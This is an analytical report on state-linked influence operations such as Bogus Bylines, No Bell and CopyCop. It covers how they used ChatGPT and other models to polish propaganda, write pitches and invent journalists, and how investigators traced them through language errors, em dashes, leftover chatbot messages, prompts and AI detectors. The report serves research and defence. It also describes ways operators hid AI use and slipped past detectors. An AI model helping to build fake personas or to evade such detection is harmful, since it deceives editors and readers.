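In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a group of ChatGPT accounts in Iran that had helped place AI-edited articles in real news outlets. OpenAI named the operation Bogus Bylines, after the seven invented journalists credited with writing the articles.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could approve before asking for a covering email to the editor. They typed their instructions in Persian, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). ChatGPT polished the drafts but wrote the emails from scratch. OpenAI sees only what users give to ChatGPT, so the drafts could have come from a person, a translation program or another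 company's model.

The operators also gave the supposed authors an online presence that editors could find. ChatGPT wrote a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook. "Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer, but an editor who checked Instagram's transparency information might have noticed that it placed his account in Iran.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles "published or syndicated" in roughly a dozen online outlets, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, which makes about six a month. The outlets were small to medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026) names several of them:

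- **International Policy Digest** carried an article by "Noah Lamington" about a revolt in the Israeli parliament.
- **The News Register** ran a column by "Sophia Gonzalez" on diplomacy as a weapon of war.
- **Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and IA Forum** published "Ericka Feusier", who wrote about insecurity in Iraq and American unemployment.

Others were the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, and Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain.

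One outlet that published the operation's articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram in August 2026. Some outlets promoted the articles on their social media accounts. If 1% of that outlet's Facebook followers saw a post promoting an article, the post would get about 20,000 views. The 1% is only an illustration, because follower counts don't measure how many people saw or opened an article.

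Fluent English probably helped more at outlets that checked submissions more closely. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before publication, so a rough draft could have appeared there. The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, got its Hoskins column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with material for years. Mina, citing The Washington Post, reports that the publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and suitable for local readers. He did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and it later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

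The operators also used ChatGPT to generate comments in Persian and English, which they often posted within minutes of one another. More than two dozen batches attacked posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel in Britain. The comments typically got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same AI service for both, so the venue probably accounts for much of the difference.

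OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, although the activity looked like the work of a company running campaigns for hire. The Jerusalem Post went further and blamed Iran itself in its headline. OpenAI also considered the operators' internal reports misleading, because they measured a comment's success by how many people had viewed the post it replied to. An unread comment under a popular video would therefore count as a success.

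### No Bell

"No Bell", a likely Russian operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, used ChatGPT mainly to generate content. One user had the model write long commentary articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

Many of the articles appeared on African news websites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political scientist with a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university library or Norway's national research database. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student from St Petersburg. South Africa's Sunday Independent was among the newspapers that published him.

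| | Bogus Bylines | No Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the accounts | Iran | Probably Russia |
| ChatGPT's work on the articles | Improved existing drafts | Wrote them from instructions |
| Invented authors | Seven | Mainly one |
| Articles found | Almost 100 | 53 under Godsin's name |
| Breakout Scale | Category Four | Low end of Category Four |
| Results on social media | Comments got a few likes | One page had about 3,000 followers, three had almost none |

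One operation used AI to polish its drafts, and the other used it to generate articles. Both produced long, competent articles in English, though the people behind them were probably working in a second language. Both also needed an invented author with a plausible career. Outlets accepted articles from both operations, so there is no sign that editors cared where the message had come from. The operations approached different outlets at different times, so the totals can't show which method worked better.

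Generating the text also took effort. The No Bell user sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which they attributed to their manager. The user asked for the style of a human journalist and tried to keep em dashes out of the text.

Editors may publish some articles for reasons other than quality. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably based in China, that generated long news articles in Spanish that news sites in Latin America published. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, and some connected that person to a Chinese company. If someone paid for publication, as the Russian documents describe for placements in Argentina, the quality of the Spanish may have mattered little.

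### Alice Donovan

Propagandists got articles by invented journalists past editors before LLMs could help write them. OpenAI compared the seven Iranian names to "Alice Donovan", a supposed freelance journalist in a Russian campaign. The Washington Post exposed her in December 2017, reporting that the FBI had been tracking her as a suspected Russian persona.

Donovan had written to CounterPunch, a left-wing American website, in February 2016, introducing herself as a beginner. The site later published several of her articles. When its editors reviewed her work after the exposure, they found passages copied from other writers.

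Her case is a useful baseline because it shows that an operator in 2016 could get fluent English by copying it. Copied prose is usually good enough to publish, and her editors accepted the articles without noticing the copying. An LLM therefore improves the chance of acceptance less than a comparison with broken English suggests. Its advantages over copying are that it hides the source better and widens the choice of material, as it probably did for DCWeekly.

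### What AI added

The cases best support the claim that AI saves effort. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the two operations in its October report closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, but that AI made some of the work easier. A competent freelancer can match a draft to an outlet's guidelines and write a polite email in an hour or two, but someone working in a second language may need most of a day.

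Savings of effort can become extra articles. If an operator has H hours and each submission takes h hours, then

**articles placed = (H ÷ h) × p**

Halving h doubles the number of articles placed if the acceptance rate stays the same and there are enough outlets to approach. There may soon be too few outlets. Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets is around eight each, and a small site will print only a limited number of columns by one unknown writer. Using seven names could help, since each can submit separately.

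Bogus Bylines' output does not show how much AI editing helped it place articles. Publication accelerated in March 2026, after war broke out between the United States and Iran, but ChatGPT had been available throughout the operation. The war gave the operators more reason to write and probably made editors more interested in the subject. Syndication can also inflate the total, because one accepted article may appear in several outlets and be counted each time.

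AI does not seem to have helped the two operations publish in many more languages. They placed mainly English articles, and AI improved the operators' writing in a language they already used. The same English article could also suit outlets in many countries, which reduced the need for translation.

Published articles can't show whether AI raised the acceptance rate, because rejected submissions leave no public record. A hundred published articles could come from 120 submissions, an acceptance rate of 83%, or from 2,000, a rate of 5%. Even a known rate would have to be compared with the share of the same drafts that editors would have accepted after a spell-check or a pass through a free translation tool. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", to the point where legitimate outlets published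 it. That is a reasonable but unconfirmed reading.

AI companies could roughly estimate how many articles operators submit by counting the pitch emails that operators ask their models to write. Investigators could then compare that count with the articles they find online. The count would miss some pitches and include others that were never sent, but it would be better than no estimate. Establishing a baseline acceptance rate would be harder, since it would require sending editors comparable articles with and without AI editing.

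Fluency probably matters most the first time an author approaches an outlet. Once an editor has published Ericka Feusier, her earlier articles become a reason to accept the next one. If LLM editing gets one column past a doubtful editor, it could therefore be partly responsible for several later ones, including some that needed no polishing. The same holds for an intermediary such as PeaceVoice, whose approval can get an article into several newspapers at once.

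The timing of the ban is weak evidence about what the operators could do without ChatGPT. According to Iran Journal, OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but the latest article appeared in October. Editors may have taken weeks to publish what they already had, or an outlet may have republished an older piece. The operators may also have switched to another model or worked without one, in which case losing ChatGPT did not immediately stop them from getting published.

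In 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve its translation without solving the main problem, distribution. Operators still had to get content in front of people "in a way that seems credible", he said (Michigan Public, 2024). Bogus Bylines is a partial exception, because its operators used AI on the pitch as well as the article. The potential gain in reach is large, because across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

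Operators can also get into the news without submitting an article. The other operation in OpenAI's October report, a Russian one called "Dark Clark", mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Its operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake email from the education authorities, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Reporters wrote these stories, so the operators had no article to edit with AI. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but it rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating so far.

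## Language errors and AI traces as clues for investigators

Fewer language errors could also extend an operation's reach by keeping it hidden longer, which would raise S, the share of views a post gets before removal. The gain depends on how much investigators relied on those errors before LLMs.

### What errors contributed before LLMs

Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran from January 2014 into 2020, is a good test of whether language errors help investigators, because its operators made many and hid almost everything else. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) at Graphika, an American social media analysis company, traced at least 2,500 of the operation's posts and articles, in seven languages, on more than 300 platforms and forums.

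The operation specialised in forged letters, articles and tweets. Graphika's *The Techniques*, a chapter of the same report, describes the writing in every language except Russian as too fluent for machine translation but marked by errors a native speaker would not make. One forged letter misspelled the name of its supposed signatory, the Spanish foreign minister. Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, found a letter forged in her name and publicly pointed out its poor English. Forum users sometimes called the writers "Russian trolls" in replies to the posts.

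The investigation began in May 2019, when Facebook's security team found a small cluster of the accounts and used technical signals, not these errors, to attribute them to Russia. Other teams used those accounts to find more. The operation's choice of targets then supported the attribution. For example, it began attacking Turkey about a week after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015.

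Nimmo and colleagues used language errors as supporting evidence. The propaganda's writers had trouble with "a" and "the" ("first the Europe, then the world"), word order in questions ("Why the truth is concealed?") and possessives ("3.15 million Germany's new citizens"), all typical difficulties for Russian speakers. But the researchers called such errors "wholly insufficient for attribution alone".

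Writers at the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known "troll factory", made the same mistakes, so the errors could not show which organisation had produced a text. Many honest Russian speakers also write "the Europe" in English. The accounts' behaviour was more informative. According to Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020), the agency's staff typically developed convincing fake personalities, while most Secondary Infektion accounts posted only once.

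Language errors helped more when Graphika wanted to know whether a newly found post belonged to Secondary Infektion. An account that posts only once has almost no behaviour to study, so the text matters more. Graphika judged that one petition about the 2018 Winter Olympics was probably part of the operation, partly because of its "trademark language errors". The petition also repeated odd claims from earlier stories, such as that China was building refugee camps along its border with North Korea. Polishing the text would have removed the errors but not the repeated claims.

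Researchers could also recognise similar activity without relying on errors. Recorded Future (2021) compared another set of forgeries, which it called Operation Pinball, with Secondary Infektion. It emphasised that both used blogs by authors who appeared only once, promotion on Reddit and several languages to obscure the source.

The operation's secrecy limited its readership because each new account started with no followers. Nimmo told infonews.ca that the operators put "a lot of emphasis on staying hidden, rather than quick virality". Graphika thought the language errors were probably one reason the posts failed in languages other than Russian, but accounts without followers would have struggled even with perfect English.

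Language played an even smaller part in identifying "Nine-emdash Line", a network that used ChatGPT for its posts and is described in OpenAI's October 2025 report. It resembled Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its accounts reused hashtags, pictures and videos from earlier Chinese operations, and had stock photographs or default usernames. OpenAI judged that these habits made the fake accounts easy to identify, but it found no technical link to Spamouflage. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the accounts on X, so fluent AI text had not hidden the network from outsiders.

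A corrected hashtag helped link posts in a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes the hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", as appearing first in slightly unnatural Japanese and later in a more idiomatic form. One YouTube channel used both forms with versions of the same video, which suggested that the same operators had updated their wording.

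Software can measure features of language in thousands of articles at once, but the results are more informative about groups of articles than about any single one. Icard and colleagues compared CopyCop's French articles with those of a mainstream press group. The propaganda averaged 0.55 for objectivity and 0.54 for subjectivity, compared with 0.74 and 0.48 for the mainstream articles. These averages don't show how often the software would classify an article correctly. The researchers also cite evidence that classifiers using only content work poorly on new outlets and topics. Proofreading would change the objectivity and subjectivity scores little, because they depend on opinion and factual detail rather than grammar.

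### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who only partly succeeded in hiding their language clues. They very likely worked from Russia and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote their instructions in Russian, asking for social media comments, mostly in English, and telling the model to conceal any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

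Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" in Israel. Its website features a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the site. One of them, about Germany, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of social democrats, liberals and greens a "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colours. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably run a Slavic draft through a machine translator that left the word untranslated.

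A linked Telegram channel, American Observer, posed as an American outlet, but its description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". One of the operators had used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture, but apparently nobody had used it to correct the description.

Polishing covers only the text to which someone applies it. ChatGPT could easily have corrected both mistakes, and the operators already had access to it. But an operation also produces articles, profiles, captions and documents, often through different people or tools, and an investigator may need only one revealing mistake. If ten pieces of text each had a 10% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one would be

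**1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65**

or about 65%. These figures are invented and assume that the mistakes are independent, but they show why it is harder to hide a whole operation than to correct one post. The faulty caption in the Stop News video was another such slip.

The institute's site also contained clues unrelated to fluency. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the Council on Foreign Relations' account of the case, reports that the list of supposed experts included at least three current or former Council members who had never heard of the institute.

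Anyone could have found these problems by searching for a sentence or emailing a professor, but OpenAI's investigation began with the AI-generated social media posts, which led to the website. The operators' use of ChatGPT helped expose parts of the operation that ChatGPT had not touched. The mistranslation was evidence that a Slavic speaker had drafted some of the articles, but not of who ran the site. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

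The posts typically got few views, although the linked Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

### Em dashes and leftover messages

AI help can leave traces of its own. The best known is the em dash, a long dash that people came to associate with ChatGPT. Nine-emdash Line got its name partly from the dashes in its posts. In the same October 2025 report, OpenAI described scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes.

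Influence operators have also removed em dashes to hide their use of AI. An article from the Trolling Stone operation appeared online almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but without the em dashes. Someone removed them from a No Bell article on a Ghanaian news site too, which left a garbled sentence where a dash had followed the word "ceasefire".

Em dashes give outsiders only weak evidence of AI use, because many people use them and operators can easily delete them. OpenAI had the original text and could match it to the published version, so it did not need to guess from punctuation. The missing dashes were useful mainly as a sign that someone had tried to hide the use of AI.

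Chatbot messages that operators publish by mistake are much stronger evidence. The Decoder reported that operators in OpenAI's early cases had accidentally posted messages from the model that revealed their text as AI-generated. DCWeekly and CopyCop made similar mistakes, and Icard and colleagues counted them in their collection of 2,646 CopyCop articles:

| What the article contained | Articles |
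|---|---|
| The model's comments on its task or source | 115 |
| A role the model had adopted, such as an expert with 30 years' experience | 81 |
| Stray English in a French article | 42 |

Together these make up about 9% of the articles. The counts are approximate because another AI model searched for the messages and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human labels. Some of the English may also have a different explanation. For example, an invitation to receive new posts by email could have come from the website's own subscription box.

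A leftover message from the AI can reveal both that the operator used AI and what they asked it to do. Its absence proves little, since anyone who reads an article before publishing it can delete the message. Operators who publish automatically, or who can't read the language, are more likely to miss it.

### Prompts as evidence

When someone asks a commercial chatbot to polish a text, the company running it may be able to see the draft, the instructions and the result. With the Varenia post, the company could see the original broken English, which readers of the proofread version would not. A polishing request can therefore reveal more about the operator's own work than a request to write something new.

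The clearest example is the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on the campaign against Takaichi and other "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for activity that matched the reports. One report mentioned a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about dissidents. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage. Another report described a campaign to spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported on such rumours in 2023.

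The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user had exposed the campaign by asking for help with paperwork. Operators in other cases made similar requests. A Trolling Stone user had ChatGPT translate instructions for a colleague, including how many posts to publish each day. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa.

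Such records can be unreliable, because operators may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, and OpenAI could not confirm many of the claims. Requests to translate or correct a text look innocent by themselves. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests, so an operator who only asks for a few posts to be proofread may be harder to catch than one who asks for a campaign plan.

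A company also sees only how people use its own service. The Chinese user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operation's own machines, which would leave no prompts for an outside company to read. Recorded Future believes that CopyCop also ran its own models. Investigators of such operations have to work from the published text.

### Tracing CopyCop's text to a model

Icard and colleagues tested Recorded Future's claim that CopyCop used models from Meta's Llama 3 family. They assumed that an LLM asked to rewrite a text changes AI-written text less than human text, because AI-written text is already closer to what the LLM would produce. If Llama 3 wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than they change mainstream articles.

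The researchers had seven models rewrite articles from both collections, using seven prompts, and scored how similar each new version was to the original. The score is 1 minus an edit ratio like the one Shan and colleagues used, so a score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

| Model that did the rewriting | Suspected by Recorded Future | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and two modified Llama 3 models | Yes | CopyCop's |
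| Mistral | No | CopyCop's, by the largest margin |
| Zephyr, which is based on Mistral | No | CopyCop's |
| Qwen 2 | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | No | Mainstream articles |

The results are consistent with CopyCop having used Llama 3, but they fit Mistral at least as well. Icard and colleagues concluded that the two model families may share a signal, or that CopyCop may have used both. The differences were statistically clear but small. Whether an article came from CopyCop or the mainstream press accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores after allowing for other factors.

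The test gives differences between averages, not the probability that a particular model wrote a particular article. To measure its accuracy, researchers would have to apply it to articles whose authorship is known and count the correct answers. The CopyCop articles also differ from the mainstream ones in subject, style and repetition, any of which could affect how much a model changes an article. The method can compare only the models researchers include, and each model took an average of 95.5 hours of computing on a graphics processor.

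Correctly identifying the model that produced a text would not identify the operator, because anyone can download Llama or Mistral. It could still help investigators decide whether two websites use the same system, or whether a company with prompt records might be able to assist.

### Detecting text that AI has only edited

Commercial detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, but they handle AI-polished text inconsistently. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of 642 academic papers. Gemini 3 Flash polished each summary and also wrote a new one from the full paper. The table shows the share that each detector flagged as AI.

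| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same summaries after AI polishing | 64% | 38% |
| New AI summaries of the same papers | 97% | 84% |
| Originals from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same summaries after AI polishing | 80% | 49% |
| New AI summaries of the same papers | 97% | 85% |

The detectors flagged none of the older originals, which predate ChatGPT. Some of the newer originals may have had AI help, so the flags on those are not necessarily mistakes. The researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so a simple grammar correction might trigger fewer flags.

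Investigators cannot tell from a detector's flag whether AI wrote a text or only edited it, because both kinds of text often receive high scores. Detection also becomes unreliable when people try to avoid it. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-assisted summaries through software designed to disguise AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

AI detectors can misclassify edited text in Arabic as well as in English. According to *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the detector Originality.AI was 96% accurate in an ordinary test of human and AI articles. But when Mistral or Gemma 3 had slightly polished human articles, it labelled 88% of them as AI-generated.

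Detectors can also mistake a foreign writer's English for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers but were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Asking ChatGPT to make the non-native writers' word choices sound more native reduced the false alarms. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native speakers' essays.

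False alarm rates vary widely between AI detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and after professional editing by a person, to test 13 publicly available detectors. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another.

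Human editing reduced one detector's false alarms from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The editors' guidelines forbade AI rewriting, and the content stayed the same, so the changes in style caused these differences. If a text's detector score rises after editing, an investigator therefore cannot assume that an LLM edited it.

Detection is even harder for short posts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software, found significantly different false-alarm rates for native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most detectors have a recommended minimum length. The raw Varenia post has 23 words, and many social media comments are shorter.

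Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag irrelevant comments if moderators used it to search for propaganda. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 comments about the port are polished propaganda. A detector that flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest would flag 400 propaganda comments and 14,925 others. Only about one flagged comment in 38 would come from the operation. The two rates are Pangram's figures for recent academic summaries, so they may not apply to comments. The more general problem is that ordinary people also use AI to polish what they write.

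### Clues lost and gained

AI polishing removes some clues, adds others and leaves many unchanged:

| Clue | Effect of AI polishing | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and idiom errors | Fewer, where operators polish the text | Anyone who knows the language well |
| Copied passages | Harder to find after paraphrasing | Anyone with a search engine |
| Reused names, pictures and account habits | No direct effect | Platforms and, in part, the public |
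| Em dashes and stock phrases | May appear, but are weak evidence | Anyone |
| Leftover chatbot messages | May appear, and are strong evidence of AI use | Anyone who sees the post |
| Prompts and drafts | New evidence, if the operator uses a company's service | The AI company |

Clues that perfect English cannot hide, such as reused names and the locations of page administrators, are important to investigators. Iran Journal reports that the name "Michael Harrison", one of the invented authors in Bogus Bylines, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Facebook pages run by Trolling Stone claimed to be Argentinian, but Facebook listed administrators in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay.

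Having fewer language errors to use as clues probably raises S in the reach formula only slightly, because errors seldom seem to have started these investigations. S could even fall if an operator's use of a commercial chatbot leads to exposure. But a ban by an AI company does not remove posts from social media, and some of the Nine-emdash Line accounts on X kept posting after OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts. Exposure reduces reach only when platforms or publishers act on it, as Meta did when it banned No Bell's Facebook pages.

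The evidence also overrepresents failures, because investigators can describe only the operations they have found, not a carefully polished campaign that nobody noticed. Operators who run their own models and check the output before publishing have the best chance of removing language errors without leaving AI traces.

The effect also differs between investigators. AI companies can now see an operation's drafts and instructions, which outsiders normally couldn't. Forum moderators and editors of small newspapers have mostly lost clues, because they can't read the prompts and AI detectors are a poor substitute. Forum users once recognised Secondary Infektion's posts by their odd English, and would have had a harder time doing so if an LLM had corrected it.

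## Accounts, advertising and audiences as limits on reach

An operation that stays hidden still needs people to see its posts. If the Varenia post appears on an account with 800 followers, some of them will see it in their feeds. The platform's recommendation system may then show it to strangers, particularly if the first viewers respond to it. Fortune (2023) explained that reposting a bot's message also signals to the platform's algorithms that they should spread it further. Operators can also pay for views by buying advertisements or hiring influencers, people with large followings who post for money. A politician or celebrity may repeat the claim to a far bigger audience than the operator's own.

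Better wording might bring more reposts and recommendations, but it multiplies an audience that the operator has to get by other means.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

The closest thing to a natural experiment on this is "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar. Some of the accounts' output was published under Rybar's own name. The main user also generated batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

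On one occasion the user got seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each on a different X account.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers on 26 January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

One model wrote all the tweets at the same time, from the same instructions, so they should be about equally fluent. Fluency therefore can't explain why one tweet got roughly 2,600 times as many views as another. OpenAI thought the accounts' follower counts were the more likely cause.

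Follower counts may not fully explain the difference in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet also got more views per follower. Its followers may have reposted more, X may have recommended the tweet to more strangers, or the smaller account may have had more fake followers. Two tweets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

We can't tell how much polish added to the tweets' reach, because all six were fluent and nobody posted a clumsy version from the same accounts. A clumsy version might have got 150,000 views or half as many. The accounts probably differed in age, subject and posting time. OpenAI couldn't establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts, so the operators may have given the best tweet to the biggest account.

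A proper test would have the same accounts post raw and polished messages in random order. It would need many posts because views vary widely. If a typical post's views differed from its account's usual number by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, researchers would need about 1,700 posts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain in views.

The tweets show how much the gain in views from fluent wording depends on the account. If fluent wording had raised views by half on both accounts, the smaller would have gained 19 views and the larger 50,000.

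Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, and many of the other accounts that posted the material had tens of thousands of followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it had spread widely across social media. The investigators saw no mainstream news outlets amplifying the content.

Rybar also seems to have seen distribution as a service it could sell. The main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services, including a network of amplifiers and paid publications in French-language media, for unnamed clients. The user's most ambitious campaign plan for Africa had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

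### Paid promotion and the Zelenskyy stories

The best evidence on advertising in OpenAI's report comes from a scam called "Date Bait". Its operators, probably based in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write promotional texts for a fake dating service and ran them as advertisements on social media. They aimed the advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and OpenAI judged this targeting a key driver of engagement. An advertisement can give a new account an audience on its first day, so good wording mainly increases the share of viewers who respond.

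VIGINUM examined 77 stories from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about President Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. It found that the campaign sometimes used fake accounts to place a story but relied mainly on paid influencers to spread it, and saw no widespread use of bot networks.

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied 11 of these stories, which the campaign released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each story contained words that people had hardly ever used about Zelenskyy, such as "Bugatti" or "Cartier". The researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned him each week, and the share of those that also used a story's keywords. They compared the four weeks before each release with the week of release and the four weeks after it.

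They made the same comparison for Google searches. They also had an OpenAI model label 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy to see whether talk of corruption rose overall or the new stories only replaced other accusations.

| Period | Posts on X that used the story's keywords | Posts on X that implied corruption | Google searches that used the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Almost none | 10.2% | 0.1% |
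| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | No reliable change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | No reliable change | No reliable change | +0.8 points |

All figures are shares of the posts or searches that mentioned Zelenskyy. The search figures come from Google's index of search interest, not from a count of searches. X carried an average of roughly 75,000 posts a day about him, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts is around 40,000.

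The rise in corruption posts shows that the stories added to the accusations against Zelenskyy. Each rise lasted only a week, but Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 stories together made corruption about 10% more prominent over the 18 months than it would otherwise have been.

Many of those involved were probably real people. Bots on X would not explain the increase in Google searches, and the results were similar or stronger without the fifth of users with the fewest followers.

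Warren and colleagues explain the spread in three steps. The campaign places a story online, then has influencers and seemingly legitimate sites carry it to larger audiences, and finally ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that influencers take the stories to communities that "want to believe" them. Politicians sometimes share the stories too. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the one about the yachts soon after it appeared. Fact-checkers examined nearly all the stories, often quickly, but only 0.3% of the labelled posts were fact-checks.

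This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. It does not compare stories that influencers promoted with similar stories they ignored, so it cannot measure how much the payments contributed. It also covers only stories that investigators had found, and investigators are more likely to find stories that spread.

The researchers did not examine the quality of the writing either. Their account suggests that the operators' own prose mattered mostly at the start, because influencers and ordinary users could then retell the story in their own words. A fluent first version might persuade an influencer's followers that the source was genuine, but the influencer already had those followers.

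Storm-1516 has continued to reach large audiences. In *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views*, Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025) contrast its stories about Moldova with those of Matryoshka, another Russian campaign, which got only modest engagement. In November 2026, YAC News reported in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) that Storm-1516 had spread false claims about three Democrats in the US midterm elections.

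### Who saw Russian posts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", also got most of its audience from a few accounts, well before LLMs could help with its English. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and collected the posts in their timelines between April and November 2016. They counted a post as an exposure if it appeared in someone's timeline, whether or not the person read it.

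Exposure to the Russian accounts was extremely uneven:

- 1% of the users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%.
- 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in the timelines.
- People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

Most people who saw the posts did not follow the Russian accounts. They saw the posts mainly through retweets by ordinary users they followed, and by election day retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the typical user's timeline had no Russian posts, and the average was about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

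Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in those eight months. The agency achieved this with human writers, who sometimes made English mistakes typical of Russian speakers.

This concentration limits what an operator can gain by improving the wording of every account's posts. If better wording had raised the audience of accounts outside the top 1% by half, total exposure would have risen by only 5.5%, because those accounts supplied 11% of it. The same increase for the top 1% would have added 44.5%.

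### Whether polish helps accounts grow

An account's following can change, however, and the top accounts may have become large partly because they wrote well. If accounts that write fluently last longer or gain followers faster, polishing their posts raises reach gradually, and a comparison of single posts like the one in Fish Food would miss that gain.

Suppose an account posts once a week, its audience grows by a fraction g each week, and the platform has a chance r of removing it before the next post. If the first post gets V views, the account can expect this many over its lifetime:

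**total views = V ÷ [1 − (1 + g)(1 − r)]**

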